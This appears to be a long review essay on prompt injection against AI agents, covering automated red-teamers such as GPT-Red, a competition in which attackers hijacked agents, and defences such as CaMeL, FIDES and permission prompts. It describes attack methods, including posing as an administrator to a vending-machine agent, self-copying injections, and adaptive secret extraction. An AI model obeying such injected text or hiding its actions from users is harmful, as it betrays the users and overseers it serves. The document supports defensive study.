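To test GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Part of that gap comes from practice on the target, since GPT-5.5 also did much better than the people once it could test its drafts. But training mattered too, because GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of test runs. The target, GPT-5.1, was also not hard to attack by the standards of mid-2026. OpenAI had trained it to resist injections, but not against a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6, which was trained against one, resisted injections far better.

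OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a small working business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in commercial jobs, had supplied an AI-run vending machine for OpenAI's office. Its agent, Vendy, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live machine, after finding in simulation that it could pose as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

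The Vendy test shows that attacks developed in simulation can work against a live agent. However, few outsiders would have such an accurate copy of the target to practise on, so the test overstates what an equally skilled outsider could do. Another test targeted a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 progressed at a similar pace on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

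These results don show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers. Anthropic made a stronger claim when it released Claude Opus 4.5, before GPT-Red existed, saying that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". That claim is about finding new attacks, while the 84% measures how often GPT-Red reaches a goal in a setting when someone else has chosen both.

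Wallace and colleagues also admit that GPT-Red has had less practice with jailbreaks, attacks hidden in images, and attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. The rules of the game let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or one set of files, so it gets no practice at spreading an attack over an email, a calendar entry and a web page that each look harmless.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a later discovery that shows some of GPT-Red's range. In June, GPT-Red found injections that made an agent do something harmful and also copy the injection into its own outgoing emails or files, where another agent might read it. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its published examples show a single agent making the copy, with no chain of infected agents. OpenAI published the finding on 25 September and has since made self-copying an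 explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, so that future models learn to resist it.

OpenAI described this type of attack as new, which is true only in a narrow sense. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 about messages that get an email assistant to forward them, and Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes three Israeli researchers' laboratory demonstration of self-replicating prompts. GPT-Red came up with the idea on its own, which is impressive for an automated tester but doesn't show whether it can anticipate ideas that nobody has published.

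OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company will not release it. That seems right given the model's purpose, but it means that outsiders can't check GPT-Red's abilities and that OpenAI is the only source for most of these results.

### Google's programme

Google's version, for the AI features in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps, relies less on one powerful attacker. Gavish lists four sources of new attacks. Human red teams simulate attacks on realistic user profiles, and automated systems generate and refine attacks. Google also rewards outside researchers who report attacks, and its staff monitor social media, blogs and press reports for published ones.

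Every attack goes into one catalogue. Staff reproduce it, check that it isn't a duplicate, sort it by technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. A system called Simula then generates variants of the attack. Google uses some of these to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. It also uses the new examples to rewrite the instructions for its model-based defences and to harden Gemini, the main model, against injected commands.

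The catalogue covers a gap in GPT-Red because it includes attacks from people who don't share the developer's assumptions about what an attack looks like. The held-back variants are a weaker part of the design. They closely resemble the known attacks in the training set, so passing a test on them is no evidence of how a model will handle a new family of attacks.

Google measures a repair by running simulated attacks against several Workspace applications with the defence off and then on. This is a sound way to find out what each defence contributes, though it would be more persuasive if Google published the results. Gavish reports that the success rate of attacks has fallen but gives no figures. VentureBeat found that the documentation for Gemini 3 gives improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute success rates for each product. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 included benchmark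 scores, but not how they changed with repeated attempts.

Anthropic has been more forthcoming, and its latest figures are the strongest evidence for this view. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. A true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios by luck, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, which they can't be.

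### Paying outsiders to find attacks

All three companies pay people to attack their agents. Google invites selected researchers to live hacking events where, as Gavish explains, they can try features before release, when flaws are easiest to repair. Anthropic has run a live bug bounty for prompt injection alongside tests by outside red teams. OpenAI offered rewards in 2025 for realistic attacks that could expose a user's data, and in March 2026 it opened a public programme for safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

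The new programme covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Jailbreaks are out of scope. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify.

OpenAI needs some threshold because a model's responses vary from run to run, and without one it would receive many reports of attacks that worked only once. But requiring an attack to work half the time is demanding. An injection that works one time in ten would be very profitable for someone who can email thousands of people, yet a researcher who finds it has no promise of payment. The rule encourages outside researchers to look for reliable attacks, which are the easiest to reproduce and fix. It leaves less reliable ones mostly to OpenAI's own attacker and to people who would exploit them.

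Outsiders can help find attacks. In 2025, security researchers told OpenAI about an email that posed as routine follow-up from a colleague and got ChatGPT to pass on an employee's details. In tests where the user had asked for thorough research on that day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks, like this one, increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people more than a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions.

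Because of such attacks, OpenAI now wants to limit the damage "even if some attacks succeed", as well as train the model to resist them. Its critics had reached the same conclusion earlier. The approach is similar to a company capping the refunds that its customer service staff can give.

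## The view that agents must be built to withstand a successful injection

David C, Willison and researchers at Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich want agents to be surrounded by limits that hold even after an injection succeeds. A refund cap works this way in a shop, because the payment system enforces it and a clerk deceived by a fraudster can't lift it. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the contest against 13 models, also called for architectural defences.

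The case for this view depends on attackers, who look for the injections a defence misses and can reuse any that work. A 99% catch rate is good for a spell-checker, because nobody goes looking for the errors it misses, but Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. A rule written in ordinary code can also have gaps, but an engineer can find them by reading the rule, whereas nobody can read a model's weights and list the emails that would fool it. The rule also needs no update when an attacker thinks of a new wording.

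David C tells designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

### What an email assistant could still do

David C passes on a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party".

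Suppose the party is a stranger who emails the user. The stranger can put a message in front of the user but has no other power over the account. Once the assistant has read that message, it should therefore be unable to:

- send, forward or answer email as the user
- open or search the user's other messages and files
- delete messages, move them or mark them as read
- accept invitations or change the calendar

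The assistant can still show the user a summary. In the resignation example, the rule would have stopped the letter, but also the out-of-office reply, unless the assistant switched that on before looking at the inbox. The rule helps less against the injection that hides a deadline from the user, because the assistant couldn't mark the message as read but could still leave it out of a summary.

The assistant would lose fewer permissions after reading a colleague's message. If the colleague can see when the user is free, the assistant may look that up while answering. This only works if the software can check who sent the message, since anyone can sign an email with a colleague's name.

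Dongol's proof also requires the tools to be dropped by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. If an agent reads a stranger's email, looks up a secret and only then locks the tool, it can leak the secret before the lock takes effect. Locking the tool just before looking up the secret isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier task.

An assistant that could never send anything again would be of little use, so designers need a way to restore that ability. Dongol's framework allows this when the agent starts a fresh session without any of the untrusted text in the model's context. An assistant could then process fifty emails by handling each one in its own session. But a product that carries memories between sessions would break the guarantee, because those memories could contain an injection. Dongol also notes that software that refuses every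 tool call passes the security test, so designers have to measure usefulness separately.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The privilege rule takes powers away from an agent after it reads untrusted input. Other designs let the agent keep its powers but make it choose its actions before it reads. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input must never be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet that standard, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

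The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot could use it to send someone a link to their last order. Text in the order can't hijack the bot, because the bot never reads it. For the same reason, a bot built this way can't summarise an email.

A plan-then-execute agent can read outside data, but it fixes its plan first. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can change what the email says. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a very limited result, such as whether the file is an invoice, so a malicious file can corrupt only its own result. Context minimisation deals mainly with direct injection,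 by deleting the user's wording before the model writes its answer.

The remaining two patterns split the work between models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed one model that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the quarantined model writes under a name such as "summary 1". The first model can put "summary 1" into an email without reading what it says.

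Willison credits other researchers with finding a flaw in this approach. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and reports the address. If someone has planted an injection in the notes, the model may report the attacker's address instead, and the agent will send the document to the attacker while still following its plan.

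### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, which repairs that flaw by tracking where each piece of data came from. CaMeL belongs to the sixth pattern, in which the agent writes its plan as a program. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

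1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter gives it the same tag.
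4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching email needs no permission. Sending it does, and the policy requires a recipient the user trusts. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

An injection in the email can change the address in the third step, but it can't remove the tag or add a step to the program, which the planning model wrote before anyone opened the email.

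On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. Completing seven percentage points fewer tasks is a modest sacrifice for a guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the security policy, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but dislikes any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies, because he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field.

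CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the flow of data but not whether the text is true. If an email gets the quarantined model to write a false summary, the interpreter delivers it to the user as planned. CaMeL's designers say they don't try to prevent this. They also demonstrated two side channels, which are ways of learning private data from how the program behaves rather than from what it sends. One depends on whether the program stops with an error.

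### FIDES and the price of strict rules

A program written in advance is awkward when the agent needs to find something out before it can decide what to do next. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan as it goes and puts the strictness into labels. Each piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If the agent makes $z$ out of $x$ and $y$, then $z$ gets the combined restrictions of both:

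$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Similarly, only people who may read both of two documents may read a summary of them. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Cara may read the summary.

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule permits a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Another permits sending data only to people allowed to read it. Designers can use either rule or both, depending on the tool. The second rule alone wouldn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it would stop the agent from sending a secret to an outsider.

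FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, much as Willison's pattern does. The planning model may read the text if necessary, but FIDES then treats everything it decides afterward as untrusted. The planning model can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The planning model can ask whether there is a request and allow only a yes or no answer. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the policy can let the agent act on it. A second query then extracts the date and names, which go into the calendar without the planning model seeing them. A malicious email could still add an unwanted meeting, but it couldn't make the agent transfer money instead.

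Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one fixed attack. The attack succeeded in 152 cases against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in none against FIDES with its checks switched on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the cases. One reason they gave for discounting a case was that the injection had altered some text without changing the plan, so the result doesn't show that FIDES prevents injections from introducing false content.

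They also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Share of tasks (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Completed by ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Completed by FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Right actions depend on what the agent reads | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

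These losses are much larger than CaMeL's seven points, but they are partly due to the model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often mixed up the names of hidden pieces of text. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

A better model won't fix all of the failures, because some of them happened when the rules worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is what a rule against acting on untrusted text is meant to prevent. The last row of the table shows how much this problem varies between types of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had expected that an email and calendar assistant would rarely need untrusted text to choose its actions, and the 5% for office work supports this, at least for the tasks that the benchmark's designers thought of.

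### Two tests against persistent attackers

The results for CaMeL and FIDES share a weakness with the early results for trained defences, because both come from tests against fixed attacks. The trained defences looked excellent in those tests until Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. In 2026, two groups tried adaptive attacks on defences outside the model.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested direct injection in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the instructions of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second model try to make it reveal them. The attacking model sent ten messages a round, kept the most promising, rewrote them and tried again, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

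Screening the user's messages failed by round 39, and written orders never to reveal the secrets failed by round 49. Marking off the user's text lasted until round 84. Telling the model which instructions had priority lasted until round 247, and repeating the security rules before and after the user's text lasted until round 277. Against each defense, the attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything at once. The strongest defense had leaked only trivial fragments in a 25-round trial, so a short test would have made it look safe.

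Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter is code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. With every defence except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, none of them a secret.

The perfect score doesn't show that secrets behind an output filter are safe, because Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching replies for the same exact text that the filter blocks. If the chatbot had spelled a secret out letter by letter or put it into code, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. They acknowledge this weakness, which Glukhov and colleagues' proof about ciphers would predict. They also saw the attacker learn about secrets from changes in how the chatbot refused,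 which a search for exact text can't catch either. The test does show that persuasion doesn't work on code. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

For agents, an output filter guards against a narrow kind of harm. It could stop an email that contains the user's account number, because the software has the number and can search for it. It couldn't have stopped the resignation letter, which contained no secret. Deep and colleagues also advise developers to keep passwords out of the model's instructions and let separate software use them, because a model can't reveal a password it was never given. This goes further than filtering and fits the privilege rule better.

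The other test, by Narisetty and colleagues, used indirect injection against Progent, a layer of software that checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the task goes on. Their adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

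Without Progent, attacks reached their goal in 25.8% of scenarios. Progent cut this to 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The adaptive attack unexpectedly did worse, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and tested it on an agent running on a small open model, which ignored every injection in the office tasks even without protection. A stronger attacker might do much better, especially by using only the tools that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company is building security products on this approach, call the result "consistent with" the view that such defences are harder to beat, and the result supports little more than that.

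Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and runs with Progent called a language model about 15 times as often as runs without it.

### When the message is the task

The most serious objection to strict limits is that people often want an agent to do what a message says. Willison's 2023 post opens with a user who asks an assistant to add the action items from a colleague's email to a to-do list, so the user wants the email to influence what the assistant does. A user who asks an agent to pay the invoices that arrived this week, or to deal with the inbox, gives messages even more influence. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these designs, because nobody has worked out which ones an agent can do securely.

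Yes-or-no questions help when the designer can foresee the choices. An agent can ask whether an email is a meeting request, an invoice or neither, and follow a fixed procedure for each answer. But for anything the designer didn't foresee, the agent has to refuse or ask the user.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that this criticism overstates the drawbacks of strict designs. They point out that critics compare a restricted agent with an unprotected one that acts freely, but companies seldom allow agents that freedom. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, asks for approval before doing anything more than reading. A fairer comparison would count how often each design has to interrupt someone.

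They made that comparison on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. An ordinary agent that requested approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. With labels added, it requested approval only when an action would break a rule, and needed 32. FIDES needed 19. When nobody was available to approve actions, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and FIDES 50%. Kolluri and colleagues' own design, Prudentia, completed 59%. It gives the planning model the labels and rules so that the model can look for a plan that doesn't break the rules.

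That is a strong answer to any company that would otherwise ask its users about everything. It is less convincing as a reply to OpenAI, which hopes for an agent that resists injections well enough to ask few questions, because even Prudentia left about 40% of tasks unfinished when nobody helped it.

Prudentia also asks for approval differently. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, an ordinary agent may ask for approval ten times, while Prudentia can ask once whether the user trusts the email and then do all ten. This means fewer interruptions, but the one answer matters much more, because trusting the email also means trusting any instruction hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would notice and stop a malicious action, and they left the design of the questions to future work.

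### People approve without reading

There is good evidence that people often don't notice when an agent asks permission to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate is weak evidence that users miss the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

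The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than people whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers got worse as the session went on, which fatigue would explain and carelessness about other people's files would not. Users' behaviour outside the experiment is also consistent with fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files and found that human review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 it wasn't clear from the request what the command would do.

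In Anthropic's figures, users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Plans come up far less often, and a person can read one and form an opinion about it. So a confirmation step is probably most useful when the agent rarely uses it and shows the user something they understand. The designs with labels help because they reduce how often the agent has to ask.

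It also matters exactly what the user approves. Dongol compares letting the agent send any one email with approving a particular email. If the user has approved any one email, an injection can then use that approval to send its own message, and the user's reply never goes out. If the user has approved a particular email, the agent can send only the text that the user saw. An attacker who can time the message precisely may still learn whether a private value matches the reply, but few users need to worry about this leak. Even approving a particular email works only if the user can see everything in it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide data in characters that don't show on the screen.

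Companies have started using models to do the reviewing instead. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most either asked the user constantly or let a model decide, with little indication of how it decided. They also reviewed 21 proposals from researchers, none of which combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code.

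A model that reviews actions can be fooled like any other model, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that David C wants. It may still review actions better than a tired person. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 indirect injection attempts against three Claude models with the automatic reviewer on, and none succeeded. That result is mostly due to the models themselves, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the reviewer. The reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent made more difference, cutting the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

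Limiting an agent's powers in advance is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the network or to other files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new ability. For browsing, OpenAI recommends a logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts. The agent then visits websites as an anonymous member of the public, which is close to what the privilege rule requires, and an injection on a web page can't use it to reach the user's bank. OpenAI gives no figures for how many people browse this way or how many attacks it prevents. The mode also can't help anyone who wants an agent to answer their email, because the agent has to log in to read it.

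## Does the supply of working attacks run out?

If an agent had 500 weaknesses and its developer fixed ten a week, none would be left after a year, and David C's restrictions would have been needed only temporarily. But if attackers can always find another way to word an injection, about as many injections will work after those fixes as before, though not the same ones, and restrictions are the only lasting protection.

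Repair can succeed without fixing every weakness, because attackers give up once the next injection costs more to find than it earns. But even if the number of weaknesses is finite, it may be too large for repair to work. At ten fixes a week, a developer would need about 1,900 years to fix a million weaknesses.

The answer also depends on whether one counts injections or weaknesses. An injection is a piece of text, and a weakness is whatever in the model lets that text work. One weakness may let thousands of injections work. The supply of injections is endless, since anyone can add a word to one that works. The number of weaknesses is unknown, and nobody has a reliable way to count them.

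### The competition of late 2025

The fullest data on the supply of working attacks come from a three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues held in late 2025. It ran on a Gray Swan site and offered $40,000 in prizes. Developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped design it.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant wrote one piece of the outside content the agent was about to read, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. The agent then took a single turn. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its reply hid this from the user.

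Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring. The organisers hid the models' names, so nobody could choose a target by reputation. They also asked that the filters some companies run around their models be turned off, because they wanted to test the models themselves.

Of the roughly 272,000 attempts that 464 participants made on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (four others were a pilot) and Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37.

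For every model, the number of successes rose in roughly a straight line with the number of attempts, so attackers late in the contest succeeded about as often as those at the start. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports "no sign of a plateau." The lines for several models steepened somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a successful strategy.

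### Why the straight line is weak evidence

Attacks can keep succeeding at a steady rate even if the supply of them is limited. If someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn containing three red balls and 97 white ones, and puts it back each time, about 3% of the draws will be red no matter how long this continues. The red balls run out only if the person keeps them instead of putting them back.

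Repairing a model removes weaknesses that attackers have found, but Dziemian and colleagues report no repairs during the contest. A weakness found on the first day would still have been there on the last, so a model with only five weaknesses could have produced a straight line, and so could one with five million. The contest therefore can't test whether repair uses up the supply of weaknesses.

The line also counts texts rather than weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attempt only if it exactly matched an earlier one on the same model and scenario, so an attempt with one word changed counted again. Among the successful attacks, they found 63 nearly identical ones from a single participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These count as 63 successes, though they quite possibly exploit only one weakness.

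The line could also have stayed straight because the attackers became more skilled as easy attacks became scarcer. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they presumably got better with practice. Luck also played a part. The organisers scored each attack once, and when they later reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. If one in every 200 attempts succeeded at random, the line would also be straight.

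Attackers in the contest did not run out of things to try against Opus 4.5, even after about 12,000 attempts with no repairs to the model. A company that keeps an old model in service for a year without updating it shouldn't expect its attackers to run out either.

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter, and it gives developers the attacks on their own models so that they can train against them. The repeated rounds could eventually provide a better test. But each round will use new scenarios and new models, so if success rates fall, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall is due to repair.

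### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models. Only 44 of these had originally beaten Opus 4.5, and those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

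The other models seem to have shared most of Opus 4.5's weaknesses, and the weaker ones seem to have had many more. If each model had its own random set of weaknesses, an attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 would have no special advantage against the others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the attacks that worked most widely may exploit something common to the way all these models follow instructions.

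This is mildly good news for repair. Something in Anthropic's training of Opus 4.5 seems to have removed weaknesses that other developers' models still had, so at least some weaknesses can be fixed. The remaining ones are more worrying, because if every leading developer's model has the same weakness, developers may not know how to remove it.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for another. Some of the 44 attacks may have beaten weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus 4.5, which would make their later success less surprising. On some models, more than half of the 44 attacks failed, so Dziemian goes too far in saying that someone who cracks the most robust model can "likely crack everything".

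Most of the attacks that had worked in the contest failed against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model added for the rerun. They succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap exists because 344 of the attacks were included for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A stronger attacker, a year later

By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Developers had received attacks on their own models to train on, which may partly explain the low rates. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether prompt injection had been solved or whether people had just stopped finding the attacks that still worked.

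The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which the agent has tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a student asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has a tool for recording blood pressure. The attacker controls text in the booking system's reply and tries to make the agent record specific readings. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values. The attacker was a group of cooperating agents, all running on the same language model, that could query the target agent up to 320 times per scenario.

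Kurakin and colleagues ran four Gemini models against one another as attackers and defenders. The Flash models are Google's lighter ones, and Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attack in the first 150 queries.

| Defender | Attacked by 3.6 Flash (%) | Attacked by 3.7 Flash (%) | Attacked by 3.8 Flash (%) | Attacked by 4 Argon (%) |
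|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

The three Flash attackers broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in about a quarter of the scenarios and Argon in none, so the supply of working attacks did run out for those attackers at that budget. In a separate set of runs, Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash in 99.1% of scenarios, so "none" is better read as "almost none", but the improvement is very large. Kurakin and colleagues don't separate the effect of training against injections from that of Argon being a more capable model.

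Working attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash became common again when Argon was the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios, less than half its score against any of the Flash attackers, while Argon itself resisted in 87%. The number of working attacks left against a model therefore depends on the attacker. OpenAI found much the same when GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on scenarios from the 2025 contest.

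This makes progress harder to judge than the falling scores on old attacks suggest. When each model attacks itself, the defender's score rises from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 82%, 73% and 87% for its successors. After that first jump, defenders have improved only slightly against equally capable attackers. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they give reason to be wary of a defender that has done well only against older attackers.

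Argon also got worse with more queries, and at the full budget of 320 it resisted in 66% of scenarios. The attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in its first 150 queries and another 21 in the next 170, so the supply of working attacks was not running out. The later queries may have been more successful because the attacking agents learned from their failures and shared what they learned. A test that stopped at 150 queries would have missed 21 of the 34 scenarios in which Argon was broken. Of the other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios at the full budget, and three open models from Chinese companies resisted in 1% each.

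### An attacker that remembers

In the main tests, the attacking agents used a fixed set of strategies prepared on an older Gemini model. Kurakin and colleagues also tested an attacker that started with no strategies but kept lessons from each success for use in later scenarios. When Argon attacked this way, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all attacks within 150 queries in 5% of scenarios. It resisted in 34% when the attacker had the prepared strategies, and in 35% when the attacker started with no strategies and kept no lessons.

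Here, finding one attack made the next one easier to find, the opposite of what should happen if the supply were running out. This is a problem for any agent that stays the same while attackers practise on it.

But the result also suggests that the attacks had something in common. A lesson from a scenario about tutoring helps in one about hotel bookings only if both share the same weakness. The 5% is therefore consistent with a small number of weaknesses that each let through a great many texts. If the developer could repair the weaknesses themselves, the supply of working attacks might run out quite easily. Kurakin and colleagues didn't repair Gemini 3.8 Flash between scenarios, so neither their experiment nor the contest can show whether it would.

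### What makes an attacker strong

Seeing the target's private reasoning helps an attacker, as OpenAI hopes, but using a better model helps more. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, letting it read the defender's reasoning lowered resistance at 150 queries from 100% to 92% for Argon and from 73% to 61% for another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Argon was the attacker and could not see the reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73% to 34%.

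Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at hacking in general are also better at prompt injection. Argon scored 87% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the four other models they compared scored between 22% and 54%. The pattern depends heavily on Argon, though. GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, on the hacking test but was no better at prompt injection.

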